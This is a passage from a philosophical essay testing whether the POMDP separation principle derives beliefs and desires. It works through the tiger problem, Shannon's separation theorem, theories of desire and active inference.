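Premises 2 to 4 follow from the separation principle and from the absence of the reward in the belief update. But the principle also allows optimal policies of other forms. In the tiger problem, an agent could keep a running count of the lead and open a door when the count reaches three. This policy is also optimal and has two modules, but the first passes on a whole number instead of a probability and uses no information about how reliable the agent's hearing is. When a reader asked whether beliefs could be skipped, Rosas agreed that some ways of implementing an optimal policy never compute them. He replied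 that beliefs are still not presupposed, because they emerge as "a natural piece of the factorisation". Calling them the natural piece is a judgement about the mathematics. It is supported by the fact that the belief state works in every POMDP, whereas counting works for the tiger problem only because every report carries the same weight.

Premise 1 needs a qualification, because although a POMDP doesn't mention the agent's beliefs, choosing its set of hidden states *S* already settles what those beliefs will be about. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is about when a physical system counts as solving a POMDP, and it treats both the hidden states and the goal as parts of an interpretation of the system. They need to exist only mathematically, and the hidden state need not match any state of the external world.

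We could state the problem without *S* by giving, for every history and action, the probability of each observation and the expected reward. The same policies would be optimal, but the solution would contain no posterior over hidden states. Rosas's premise is strictly true of this version, while his conclusion about the interface needs the version with hidden states.

The starting probabilities *b*₀ raise a similar difficulty. If someone tossed a coin to decide where to put the tiger, ½ is a fact about the coin. If nobody has any idea how the tiger got there, ½ looks more like somebody's belief, and in that case the problem already contained a belief.

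Premise 5 is purely a matter of interpretation. No theorem establishes what counts as playing the role of belief or desire, so we have to compare the two modules with what people ordinarily mean by those words. The inference module does well on the direction-of-fit test, because new evidence corrects its output. It also fits the asymmetry that *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* describes. After two reports of "left", the correct belief state is 0.970 whatever the agent wants, whereas opening a door is correct only relative to some reward. The control module is harder to interpret as desire, because it depends on more than reward.

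Rosas limits his conclusion in two ways. He calls the separation principle normative, meaning that a designer can follow it to build an optimal agent, but any given agent need not work that way. For example, training a network end to end to earn reward need not produce an estimator that feeds a planner. He also concedes that the problem included a reward from the start, and in another post, *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, he explores how to obtain utilities from the range of outcomes an agent can bring about.

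### Shannon's two engineering teams

Rosas uses the term "separation principle" for any result that lets people solve a problem by solving its parts independently. Most problems can't be solved this way. For example, minimising each term of *x*² + (*x* − 2)² separately doesn't minimise the sum, because the first term is smallest at *x* = 0 and the second at *x* = 2, while the sum is smallest at *x* = 1.

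He models his argument on a theorem from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded. To send a long message over a noisy line, an engineer first compresses it by removing its predictable parts. The engineer then adds error correction, which consists of extra digits chosen so that the receiver can repair damage from the noise. Shannon's source-channel separation theorem implies that, under fairly mild conditions, two teams can design the compression and the error correction independently, and the combined system will be as good as any they could have designed together.

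Suppose a weather station records each day whether it has rained, and it rains on one day in ten, independently of the days before. A good compression code turns 10,000 days of records into about 4,690 binary digits. If the line that carries them flips 15 digits in every 100 at random, about 12,000 transmitted digits are enough to deliver a record this long almost without error, and no scheme can manage with substantially fewer. The compression team has to know how often it rains, the error-correction team has to know how noisy the line is, and neither needs the other's information. If the line gets worse and flips 30 digits in every 100, the error-correction team has to design a new code, which will need about 39,500 digits, but the compression code can stay the same.

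Programmers aim for the same kind of independence. *Separation of Concerns*, another LessWrong post, describes the practice of assigning different concerns to different subsystems so that people can optimise each one separately. It calls beliefs and desires the most obvious example, but says the separation may be imperfect even in principle.

Rosas claims that inference and control are independent in the same way that compression and error correction are. If the reward alone changes, only the control module needs an update, and if the environment alone changes, only the inference module does. Designers could therefore develop, improve and replace each module independently.

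The result about control is stronger than Shannon's in one respect. His theorem describes a limit that codes approach as messages get longer, whereas an agent that uses the belief state loses nothing even in a two-step problem. But the independence that Rosas describes holds in only one direction.

### When the reward changes

The claim about rewards is correct, as the tiger problem with its two penalties illustrated. The one exception is an agent that observes its rewards as they arrive, because changing the reward function also changes what some of its evidence means.

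The claim also depends on the inference module computing the full belief state. One reader objected that it is wasteful to have beliefs about things that will never matter to the agent. Rosas agreed, and said that a more efficient module would estimate only the features of the environment relevant to the task. For example, if the tiger's growl reveals whether it is old or young, but its age doesn't affect the rewards, the more efficient module would ignore its age. If a new reward did depend on age, that module would discard information the agent needed, and the designer would have to revise it along with the control module. An inference module that works for any reward has to track everything that could matter to some reward.

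### When the environment changes

The claim about environments is false in general. The agent whose hearing failed was one counterexample, and the ship is another. If its rudder loses half its effect, so that *β* falls from 1 to 0.5 while the other constants stay at 1, the gain *L* rises from 0.618 to 0.781, and the best correction at 10 metres off course rises from 6.18 metres to 7.81. The control module changes even though the costs and the helmsman's estimate of the ship's position stay the same.

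Rougher seas or a worse instrument, however, would not change *L*. For such changes in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, Rosas is right that only the inference module needs revising.

Outside that class, a sensor that gets worse without failing completely can also require a new control module. Rosas doesn't work through an example, but we can calculate one from the simplified tiger problem with the penalty set to −20.

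The first agent hears correctly with probability 0.85 and has heard "left" once. Its belief state is 0.85 and, as before, listening again is worth 7.41, while opening the right-hand door is worth only 5.50.

Now take an agent whose hearing is right with probability 0.7, and which has heard two reports of "left". Its belief state is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845, and opening the door is worth 5.34. A third "left" has probability 0.638 and would make the door worth 7.81. A "right" would reduce the lead to one, where the best policy is worth 2.90. Listening is therefore worth

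−1 + 0.638 × 7.81 + 0.362 × 2.90 = 5.03

| Accuracy of hearing | Reports so far | Belief state | Value of opening | Value of listening | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | "left" | 0.850 | 5.50 | 7.41 | Listen |
| 0.70 | "left", "left" | 0.845 | 5.34 | 5.03 | Open |

The two agents have the same reward and almost the same belief state, yet they should do different things. The difference between 0.850 and 0.845 can't be the reason, since the less certain agent is the one that should open the door. The best action can also differ when the belief states are identical. Suppose the first agent, with its belief state at exactly 0.85, learns that from now on its hearing will be right only 70 per cent of the time. Opening is still worth 5.50, but the value of listening drops from 7.41 to 5.13, so the agent should now open the door.

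Revising only the inference module can therefore leave the agent with a poor policy. With a penalty of −20 and hearing of 0.85, the optimal control module opens a door once the agent is about 93.3 per cent sure where the tiger is. Suppose the agent's hearing then deteriorates to 0.7, and its designers follow Rosas's rule and revise only the inference module. Leads of two, three and four now produce belief states of 0.845, 0.927 and 0.967, so the old control module waits for a lead of four, which takes 9.35 reports on average. Opening a door is then worth 9.02, which makes the whole policy worth 9.02 − 9.35 = −0.33. If the designers had also revised the control module, the agent would open a door at a lead of two and could expect 1.90.

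They would even have done better to revise nothing. The old inference module would wrongly put the probability at 0.970 after a lead of two, the old control module would open the door, and the agent would get 1.90 after all. The two errors cancel exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the half-revised agent does so badly for a general reason. With poor hearing, each report reduces the agent's reward by as much as before and provides less information, so the agent should settle for less certainty. The old control module still requires a degree of certainty that was worth reaching only when reports were more informative.

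*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that mismatches of this kind are likely. Advanced agents make plans to improve their awareness of their situation, so that awareness is closely coupled to their goals and to their ability to carry out plans. Parts that people mix and match at will would therefore probably work less well than parts adapted to each other, though the post says it is hard to tell how much less.

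The weather station's engineers don't have this problem because error correction must always deliver every digit of the compressed message, so neither team has to decide whether the next digit is worth sending. But the tiger agent has to decide whether the next report is worth getting, and it can't do so without knowing how good its hearing is.

Rosas could reply that a careful designer would include the quality of the agent's hearing in the hidden state, giving four states: tiger left or right, with good or poor hearing. The inference module would track both the tiger's position and the quality of the hearing. A control module designed for this larger problem would not have to change when the agent's hearing got worse, because the belief state would reflect the change. But this works only because the designer has already calculated what to do with each kind of hearing and specified how likely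 the hearing is to change. The control module still depends on a world model, now a larger one. If the environment changed in a way the designer had not included in the hidden states, both modules might again need revising.

### Whether the control module is the seat of desire

Rosas identifies the control module with desire because it is the only part of the policy that reward directs. But reward alone does not determine the control module. The two agents in front of the doors want the same things to the same degree, yet their control modules differ. If a control module were just a set of desires, an agent's desires would change when its hearing got worse.

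Ordinary belief-desire explanation handles the case more easily. One agent listens again because it thinks another report would be worth it, and the other agent doesn't think so. They differ in their beliefs about means. McGinn gives everyday examples of such beliefs in *Belief, Desire, and Action*. Someone who drives to a place wants to get there and believes that driving is the best way to do so, and it is natural to analyse taking an umbrella out in the rain or knocking in a nail with a hammer the same way. Churchland's statement of the rule behind folk psychology also includes a belief about means, namely that *q* would bring about *p*.

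The belief state contains no beliefs about means in this sense. It gives the probability that the tiger is on the left, but not what would happen if the agent listened again or opened a door. That information is in *T* and *O*, and the control module uses it to choose an action. For the woman who runs back down the street, the belief state would include the probability that her ticket is at home. She also believes that running home will get her the ticket in time for the train, but in a separated policy that belief is part of the control module.

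The reward *R* is therefore a better candidate for desire than the control module is. It also does better on the direction-of-fit test, under which new evidence alone should not change a desire. If the agent learns that its hearing has deteriorated, it has a reason to change its control module, but *R* stays the same. The control module is more like a plan that sets out what to do in each belief state. It combines what the agent wants with what it knows about how to get it, and the plan need not keep the two separate. For example, the rule "open a door at 93.3 per cent" has no separate parts for the tiger's penalty and the accuracy of the agent's hearing.

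However, identifying desire with *R* weakens the derivation. The separation principle separates the agent's estimate of the present state from the rest of the policy, but it does not separate the reward from the world model. Those were already separate entries in the tuple that defined the problem, and the agent has to combine them to find an optimal action.

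## How rewards and posteriors compare with ordinary desires and beliefs

If the reward *R* is the best candidate for desire, then whoever wrote down the decision problem supplied the desire. The separation principle shows what an optimal agent can do with a desire it already has. Rosas concedes that the principle explains only why we can treat desires separately from beliefs. To explain why agents have desires at all, he suggests natural selection or the enactive tradition, which starts from how living things maintain themselves.

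One of his readers raised the further difficulty that what people find rewarding can change with their tastes, whereas *R* is fixed. A POMDP can handle part of this. Someone who has never eaten an olive doesn't know whether she likes them, so we can include her liking in the hidden state as an unknown constant, and the first olive will provide evidence about it. But when someone comes to like olives after years of hating them, her taste has changed, so we can't treat her liking as a constant that she has discovered.

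A designer could add the agent's current taste to the hidden state and let *R* score each experience by the agent's taste at the time. The agent would then maximise a single fixed function across all the tastes it might have. If a pill would replace its love of opera with a stronger love of television, the agent would have a reason to take it. Many opera lovers would refuse the pill, even if they were sure they would enjoy television more, because they want opera.

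### Reward, value, goal and desire

With the penalty at −100, an agent that has heard the tiger twice on the left listens again, even though listening has a reward of −1, because the value function *V* also includes the rewards the agent can expect later. *V* therefore depends on the world model as well as on *R*.

Philosophers similarly distinguish intrinsic desires, for things people want at least partly for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things they want as a means. The agent's desire to listen is instrumental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a rational person wants a means more strongly the more they want the end and the more useful the means seems. Backward induction makes the same calculation numerically.

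A goal is usually a condition that an agent either meets or fails to meet, such as finding the prize. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses goals of this kind in its mathematical version of Dennett's idea, in which the agent tries to maximise the probability that some success happens at least once. A tiger agent with only that goal would have no reason to stop listening at any particular lead, since waiting for a larger lead would always improve its chances. When it should stop depends on how many reports the prize is worth, which a reward function specifies.

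An ordinary desire can be much less definite than *R*. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Nora wants a cup of tea. If the tea turns out to be stale, laced with arsenic or brought by a robber, she may protest that this isn't what she wanted, although she had never thought about robbers. *R* has to assign a number to each of these cases from the start.

In other ways a desire involves more than *R* does. Nora's thoughts keep turning to tea, the idea of it pleases her, and having it seems good to her. None of these effects follows from having a reward function, but some philosophers think that one of them, and not the tendency to act, makes her state a desire.

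People also want things they can't affect. The encyclopedia's examples include wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour whatever one does. Suppose we add 5 to an agent's reward for every sunny day in the next month, and the agent can't affect the weather. The value of every policy rises by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same and show no liking for sunshine. A defender of the action-based theory can reply that these are only wishes, but such attitudes do affect what people do. Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game, keeps looking for news of it. An optimal agent would not give up even a little reward to get news that couldn't change its later actions, unless the reward function also rewarded getting the news.

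### Why an agent trained on a reward need not want it

So far we have used the reward to judge policies. In training, it is also a signal that changes the system, and a system can respond to that signal without aiming for the reward.

Habits are the simplest case. If a rat presses a lever when a light comes on and then receives food, the food can strengthen the link between the light and the pressing until the light alone makes the rat press. Another rat, whose behaviour is goal-directed, learns that pressing leads to food and presses if it wants food. The two rats behave alike in familiar conditions, but after a large meal the rat with the habit may keep pressing while the other stops.

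A trained agent can also end up wanting something that merely accompanied the reward. Suppose the prize always came in a green box during training. An agent that wanted green boxes would have opened the same doors and earned the same reward as one that wanted prizes. The training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, and the difference would show only when somebody put a prize in a red box.

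In many learning systems, the signal that causes learning is not even the reward itself. It is a prediction error, the difference between how well things turn out and how well the system expected them to turn out:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next state) − *V*(present state)

where *r* is the reward just received. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes a well-known experiment of this kind, which Wolfram Schultz's group published in 1992. Monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, their dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the burst came when the light blinked, and there was none for the juice.

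The formula reproduces this pattern. Let the juice be worth 1, with no discounting. At first *V* is zero everywhere, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, *V* is 1 once the light has blinked and still about 0 before that, because the monkey can't tell when the light will come. The light now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The monkey presumably still wants juice, so its desire can't simply be the burst that the juice produces.

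### Desire as a part of the learning system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder offers a more careful theory, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In later work with Nomy Arpaly, he writes that to have an intrinsic desire for something is to "constitute" it as a reward. They give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who takes a matching step back as his partner approaches. She smiles, and if his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile or something it stood for, such as her approval. On this view, the desire is the lasting arrangement that makes such signals possible, so people can have desires while they are asleep.

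The learning theory deals well with a problem for action-based accounts of desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it seems odd to say that he wants them on. On the learning theory, he can have this disposition without wanting the radios on.

If Schroeder is right, a system that learns from a reward wants that reward more or less by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michael Bratman among the critics who object that, on this definition, a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, disliking cloudy ones, or being moved to do anything. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, and that scientists may discover its real nature to be quite unlike its familiar effects.

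The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire* explains that Schroeder's argument also depends on equating two senses of "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person wants and is given. In learning theory, it is whatever reinforces behaviour. If these are the same thing, and ordinary words can name natural kinds, then a theory of reinforcement will also reveal the nature of desire. It is easy to equate the two senses in POMDPs as well. *R* sounds like desire partly because it is called a reward, but it is defined only as the number whose expected total a policy maximises.

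Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks that Schroeder and Arpaly chose the wrong part of it. In one of his examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. On Schroeder and Arpaly's theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the Milky Way. They can say that Marge really wanted anything that tastes like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge came to want frog legs only after she had tasted them. He therefore identifies desires with expected rather than received reward. He also argues that a desire has to be able to cause the action that obtains its object, and that the response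 to receiving the object comes too late to do this.

The received reward in this dispute corresponds roughly to *R* and the expected reward to *V*, though Pober means the near future and *V* covers the entire future. The dispute matters for the separation argument because new evidence doesn't change desire if desire is like *R*, but news about how the world works does change it if it is like *V*, since it then already depends partly on the world model. Arpaly and Schroeder see a related problem, which is that predictions are true or false, while in their view desires are neither.

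Addiction shows how far ordinary desires can diverge from rewards. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write that once addiction is under way, the desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own". Pober takes Berridge's findings to mean that an addict's reward system keeps overestimating how rewarding the drug will be, although he admits that Berridge interprets them differently. Arpaly and Schroeder count this overestimate as a faulty prediction, so the addict may not intrinsically want the drug as much as it seems, whereas Pober counts it as the desire itself. Neither description can fit an optimal policy, because its *V* always follows correctly from *R*, *T* and *O*, so the separation principle doesn't derive the addict's state under either one.

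### Utilities from what an agent can bring about

In August 2026, Rosas tried starting without a reward. In *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, he describes an agent by its capability space, an idea he takes from Roy Fox. Each policy produces a probability distribution over the possible courses of events, and the capability space *C* is the set of all the distributions the agent can produce by its choice of policy. The definition assumes that the agent can choose between policies at random, which makes *C* convex, and that *C* includes its boundary.

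Rosas then applies the Legendre-Fenchel transform, which describes a convex function by its tangent lines instead of its points. The transform of a function *f* is

*f*\*(*y*) = maxₓ [ *xy* − *f*(*x*) ]

For *f*(*x*) = *x*², the maximum is at *x* = *y*/2, so *f*\*(*y*) = *y*²/4. The tangent with slope 6 touches the curve at *x* = 3 and crosses the vertical axis at −9, which is −*f*\*(6). Transforming *y*²/4 in the same way gives *x*² back, so the list of tangents contains the same information as the curve.

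To transform a set, we first turn it into a function. Let *I*(*p*) be 0 if the distribution *p* is in *C* and infinite if it isn't. The transform of *I* is

*I*\*(*u*) = max Σₓ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*), over all *p* in *C*

Here *x* is a possible course of events and *u* assigns each one a number. The sum is the expected value of *u*, so *I*\*(*u*) is the highest expected utility the agent could achieve if *u* were its utility function. Utilities therefore appear even though the setup didn't assume them. Transforming back recovers *C*, because a distribution belongs to *C* exactly when its expected utility is at most *I*\*(*u*) for every *u*.

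For example, suppose a tiger agent must open a door after exactly one report, and we track only whether it finds the prize or the tiger. It finds the prize with probability 0.85 if it opens the door where the tiger was not reported, and 0.15 if it opens the other. It can reach any probability in between by choosing at random between the doors, so *C* is the range from 0.15 to 0.85. If the prize has utility 1 and the tiger 0, the agent's highest expected utility is 0.85, which is the top of the range. If the utilities are swapped, the highest is again 0.85, so the lowest possible probability of finding the prize is 0.15. These two values determine all of *C*.

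In this example, an agent that wants the prize and an agent that wants to meet the tiger have the same capability space and the same transform. The transform includes every possible utility function, so it doesn't show which one is the agent's own or why the agent wants anything. Rosas notes that these utilities lack their usual meaning and serve only as another way of describing what the agent can bring about. He thinks this description could be useful in AI alignment, where people need to know what a system could do as well as what it happens to do.

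### Appeals to natural selection

Natural selection does offer such a reason. Animals with internal states that drove them towards food and away from predators left more offspring than animals without them. This explanation doesn't presuppose desires, because it starts from differences in the number of offspring. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and David Papineau use it to define desires as states that have the biological function of producing certain actions, even when they fail to produce them.

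But selection has the same gap as training. It favours whatever leads to more descendants, while the animals want food, warmth and mates. Most have no concept of a descendant. If we make reproductive success the reward *R* in a POMDP, an optimal policy would pursue it directly, and no actual animal does. If we make *R* what the animals want, we are assuming desires again.

Selection also explains little about particular human desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to win for its own sake. He was not born with this desire, and philosophers disagree about whether people can acquire new intrinsic desires through reasoning.

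### Preferences written as expectations

Some theories of the brain drop the assumption, made so far, that an agent has something other than beliefs. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error in its predictions, either by changing a prediction or by acting to make it come true. Supporters of the theory call this combination active inference. On this view, an agent seems to need only one kind of state, a prediction.

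The standard objection is that such an agent should find a dark room and stay there, since darkness is easy to predict. Supporters reply that the agent also predicts that it will have a full stomach. As it gets hungry in the dark, this prediction fails, and the agent can correct the error only by going out to eat. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this version optimistic, because the agent must keep expecting good things whatever the evidence.

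This resistance to evidence is also a weakness. *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) builds on David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences". As Junker and colleagues explain the challenge, which they credit to the philosopher Klein, a thirsty agent must hold on to a prediction such as "when I'm thirsty, I drink water" despite contrary evidence if the prediction is to make it act. Yet the agent must give up that prediction when it learns that the water is contaminated. It would need an enormous list of exceptions for every prediction of this kind. An agent with separate desires can stop wanting the tap water and keep its other beliefs as they are.

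A newer version of active inference, from 2015, uses a POMDP. The agent's model contains the probabilities of state changes and observations, like *T* and *O*, but instead of a reward it has a probability distribution over the observations the agent prefers. Junker and colleagues quote one of the theory's textbooks, which claims that this "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief".

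We can replace the tiger agent's rewards of 10 and −100 with a distribution of preferred outcomes by making each outcome's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. Finding the prize is then *e*¹¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, times as likely as meeting the tiger. Someone who believed that would open a door at once. The agent listens because it has another distribution, its belief state, which at the start makes the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. The two distributions are different kinds of state even if we call both of them beliefs, because one represents what the agent prefers and the other represents where the tiger might be.

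Junker and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Its preferences behave like desires because they guide its choices and don't change as it learns about its surroundings. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), who include the theory's founder, Karl Friston, agree in *Active Inference* that this version of the theory preserves the classical division between beliefs and desires.

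The preferred distribution is not just a reward in disguise, however. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of two terms. One, called ambiguity, is high when observations would reveal little about the hidden state. The other, called risk, measures how far the expected observations *Q*(*o*) depart from the preferred ones *P*(*o*):

risk = Σₒ *Q*(*o*) ln [ *Q*(*o*) / *P*(*o*) ]

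Suppose the agent always sees colours correctly, so that ambiguity is zero, and its preferred distribution is 80 per cent red and 20 per cent blue. A policy that guarantees red has a risk of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22, while one that produces red 80 per cent of the time and blue 20 per cent has a risk of zero, so the agent chooses the second. If we use ln *P*(*o*) as an ordinary reward, the expected reward is −0.22 for guaranteed red and −0.50 for the mixture, so the agent chooses guaranteed red. A person who likes red better than blue would usually do the same.

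Some researchers have tried to let the agent learn its preferences, as well as its beliefs, by Bayesian updating. In simulations from 2021, an agent came to prefer whatever it had encountered most often, and if it ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this agent to a traveller who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that he must like it and eats it for the rest of his life. The simulations are good evidence against treating preferences as one more set of beliefs, because the agent learned the wrong preferences when it updated them by the rule that suits beliefs.

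The post *On Goal-Models* suggests a more modest connection, in which goals are the same type of thing as world models, except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. This is compatible with beliefs and desires being different kinds of state. A map of a town and a plan for a new town can use the same symbols, but planners correct them for different reasons.

### Desires as beliefs about value

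An older way of denying the division between belief and desire is to say that wanting something just is believing it would be good. This would explain why people so often want what they judge to be good. But it does not easily account for the desires of rats, which seem to want to get away from cats without thinking of anything as good.

David Lewis argued that one precise version of the idea contradicts decision theory. Let *A* be the proposition that someone goes to a school meeting and *G* the proposition that her going would be good. According to the thesis, the strength of her desire to go, *W*(*A*), always equals her probability for *G*:

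*W*(*A*) = Pr(*G*)

In the decision theory Lewis used, *W*(*A*) measures how good she expects things to be if *A* is true. Learning that *A* is true therefore leaves *W*(*A*) as it was. But the thesis also applies after she has learned *A*, when her probability for *G* is Pr(*G* | *A*). It follows that

Pr(*G*) = Pr(*G* | *A*)

and this has to hold whatever she learns. It doesn't. Suppose she starts with a probability of ½ for each proposition and regards them as independent, so that the four combinations are equally likely. Then she learns that at least one of the two is true. This rules out one combination and leaves three, and *G* is true in two of them, so Pr(*G*) rises to ⅔. Of the two combinations in which *A* is true, *G* is true in one, so Pr(*G* | *A*) is still ½. Her desire to go would have to have a strength of ⅔ and of ½ at once.

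Several philosophers have answered Lewis by changing the formula. If we set *W*(*A*) equal to Pr(*G* | *A*), the contradiction disappears, since the strength is ½ before and after. But the thesis then adds little to the decision theory, which already implied that she wants to go to the extent that she expects good to come with going.

Alex Gregory defends a different version, on which desires are beliefs about normative reasons for action. Someone can be certain that she has a weak reason to go to a meeting, and so want only mildly to go. The strength of her desire depends on how weighty she thinks the reason is and need not match any probability, so Lewis's equation doesn't apply to this version as it stands.

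The separation principle can't settle the matter, because a designer can write the same problem in two ways. Usually, *R* encodes what the agent wants. But the designer could instead include in the hidden state all the facts about which outcomes are good, and have *R* simply reward the agent for doing good. Every agent would then have the same reward function, and agents that wanted different things would differ in their belief states. The theorem holds for both formulations. However, the second also requires *O* to specify how probable each observation is if one thing is good rather than another, and people who follow Hume think that no observation could be evidence about what is good.

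### Degrees of belief and outright belief

A belief state responds to evidence as beliefs should, but it contains only probabilities, and people also believe things outright. After two reports of "left", the agent assigns a probability of 0.970 to the tiger being on the left, but it isn't obvious whether it believes outright that the tiger is there.

One answer is to set a threshold and count anything with a probability above, say, 0.95 as believed. With twenty separate pairs of doors and two reports of "left" at each, the agent would then believe of each tiger that it is on the left, because each probability is about 0.970. But the probability that all twenty are on the left is only 0.970²⁰, or about 0.54, so the agent wouldn't believe that they all are. People who believe twenty things outright usually think they are committed to all twenty being true together.

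If we instead say that an agent believes something when it is ready to act on it, its beliefs depend on its rewards. At a posterior of 0.970, for example, the agent opens the right-hand door if the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 20, but listens again if the penalty is 100. Beliefs would then lack the independence from rewards that made the inference module seem to contain them. The separation principle avoids both problems because the control module doesn't need outright beliefs, so the principle gives no reason for an agent to have them.

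### False beliefs and wrong models

An ordinary belief that the tiger is on the left is false if the tiger is on the right. But an agent whose belief state gives a probability of 0.970 to the left has made no mistake in that case, because reports like the ones it received are misleading about 3% of the time.

The agent makes real mistakes when its model is wrong. Suppose its hearing is right only 70 per cent of the time, but its inference module uses a figure of 85 per cent. After two reports of "left", it will compute a probability of 0.970 instead of the correct 0.845. Strictly, 0.970 is not a belief state, because the definition uses the true *T*, *O* and *b*₀. But it is at least as good an example of what people mean by a belief as the correct number is.

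Researchers who interpret systems as agents avoid this restriction. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* allows hidden states that match nothing in the external world, and McGregor and colleagues leave the true environment out of their framework, so a system may count as believing that it lives in a quite different one. Wilson and colleagues use mistaken models to explain behavior. When an active-inference agent behaves strangely, they look for the cause in its beliefs, preferences or model, because it always chooses correctly by its own standards. Their approach therefore cannot describe a person who sees what would be best, wants it and still does something else.

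The proof of the separation principle works for any model, true or false. If we apply it to the agent's own model, we get a policy that is optimal according to that model, with a posterior that can be badly wrong. This makes the result much more like ordinary belief. But we can no longer claim that the agent earns as much reward as possible in the real world, and without that claim, the derivation only describes how one kind of agent happens to work.

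Even then, the agent can't be surprised the way people can. If its model leaves out the possibility that the tiger has escaped, the agent assigns that possibility zero probability, and no sequence of reports can raise it. A person who kept hearing "left" and "right" in equal numbers might wonder whether there was a tiger.

### Seven biscuits

Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues use this example to show a limit of their framework, which belief states share. A belief state gives a probability to each state of the world, and the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is true. "There are seven biscuits" and "the number of biscuits squared is 49" are true in exactly the same states, so they always have the same probability.

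With a larger jar, the difference matters in practice. A person may know that there are 1,001 biscuits without knowing whether thirteen children can share them equally. Each child can have 77, but most people need time to work that out, and some will get it wrong. The belief state gives the answer probability 1 as soon as it gives the count probability 1, so the framework can represent ignorance about the jar but not about arithmetic.

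Adding the agent's own calculations to the hidden state, so that having done the division and not having done it are different states, wouldn't help. The inference module already has to do faultless arithmetic to compute the posterior, so an agent with such a module would have nothing left to find out. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the problem needs a good deal of new formal machinery. When they ascribe a belief to a system, they claim only that it behaves consistently with that belief, whether or not it thinks about the belief.

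## Many belief-desire pairs for one pattern of behaviour

Consistency with behaviour is a weak condition. Suppose an observer watches an agent in front of the two doors, hears every report that it hears, and finds that it always listens until one side leads by two and then opens the other door. The observer now knows the agent's whole policy, but not how far the agent trusts its hearing or how much it minds meeting the tiger. With the prize at 10 and each report at −1, at least three answers fit:

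| Accuracy the agent assumes | Reward for meeting the tiger | Belief state at a lead of two | Expected value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −20 | 0.970 | 6.41 |
| 0.85 | −10 | 0.970 | 6.71 |
| 0.70 | −20 | 0.845 | 1.90 |

Opening at a lead of two is the optimal policy in every row. The first two rows differ only in what the agent wants, and the first and third only in what it believes. Many other pairs also make this policy optimal. If the agent assumes an accuracy of 0.85, the penalty can be anywhere between about 4.1 and 52.8, and if it assumes 0.7, between about 6.9 and 26.

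The separation principle goes from a decision problem to a policy. An observer has to infer the problem from the policy, and many problems lead to the same policy.

### Attributing goals and beliefs from outside

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, study this reverse direction in general. They describe a system only by its inputs and outputs, and call this description a transducer. A transducer consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that gives a new transducer for each possible next output and input. The tiger policy starts as a transducer that is certain to output "listen". After the input "left", it becomes one that also outputs "listen" but will open the right-hand door if the next input is "left" again. After "left, right", it becomes the original transducer again. Two machines that work in completely different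 ways count as the same transducer if they can't be told apart by their inputs and outputs.

The environment is also a transducer. It takes the agent's actions as inputs and returns observations, along with a success signal that the agent can't see. McGregor and his co-authors call an environment with such a signal a teleo-environment, and a policy is optimal for it if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. Whenever a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, they allow an observer to say that the agent wants that success and believes that the world works like that environment.

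This gives a fourth account of the tiger agent. Suppose that success means finding the prize and that listening has no penalty, but that each round of listening carries a 5 per cent chance that the prize vanishes for good. With hearing accuracy of 0.85, the best policy is again to open a door at a lead of two. On this account the agent is in a hurry, doesn't mind listening, and avoids the tiger only because finding it means missing the prize.

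### A goal for every deterministic system

A deterministic policy never chooses at random. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, so anyone who knew the goal and the belief could work out exactly what the system would do.

The proof constructs a test that only the given policy is certain to pass. As long as the system acts as the policy would, the environment returns a random observation at each step and, with probability 3/4, a success. If the system ever acts differently, it enters a "doom" environment, where it can never succeed. The given policy is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of having had no success after *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ. Every other policy has some chance of failing. One that is sure to depart from the given policy at the first action fails with probability 1/4, and one that is sure to depart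 first at the third action fails with probability 1/64.

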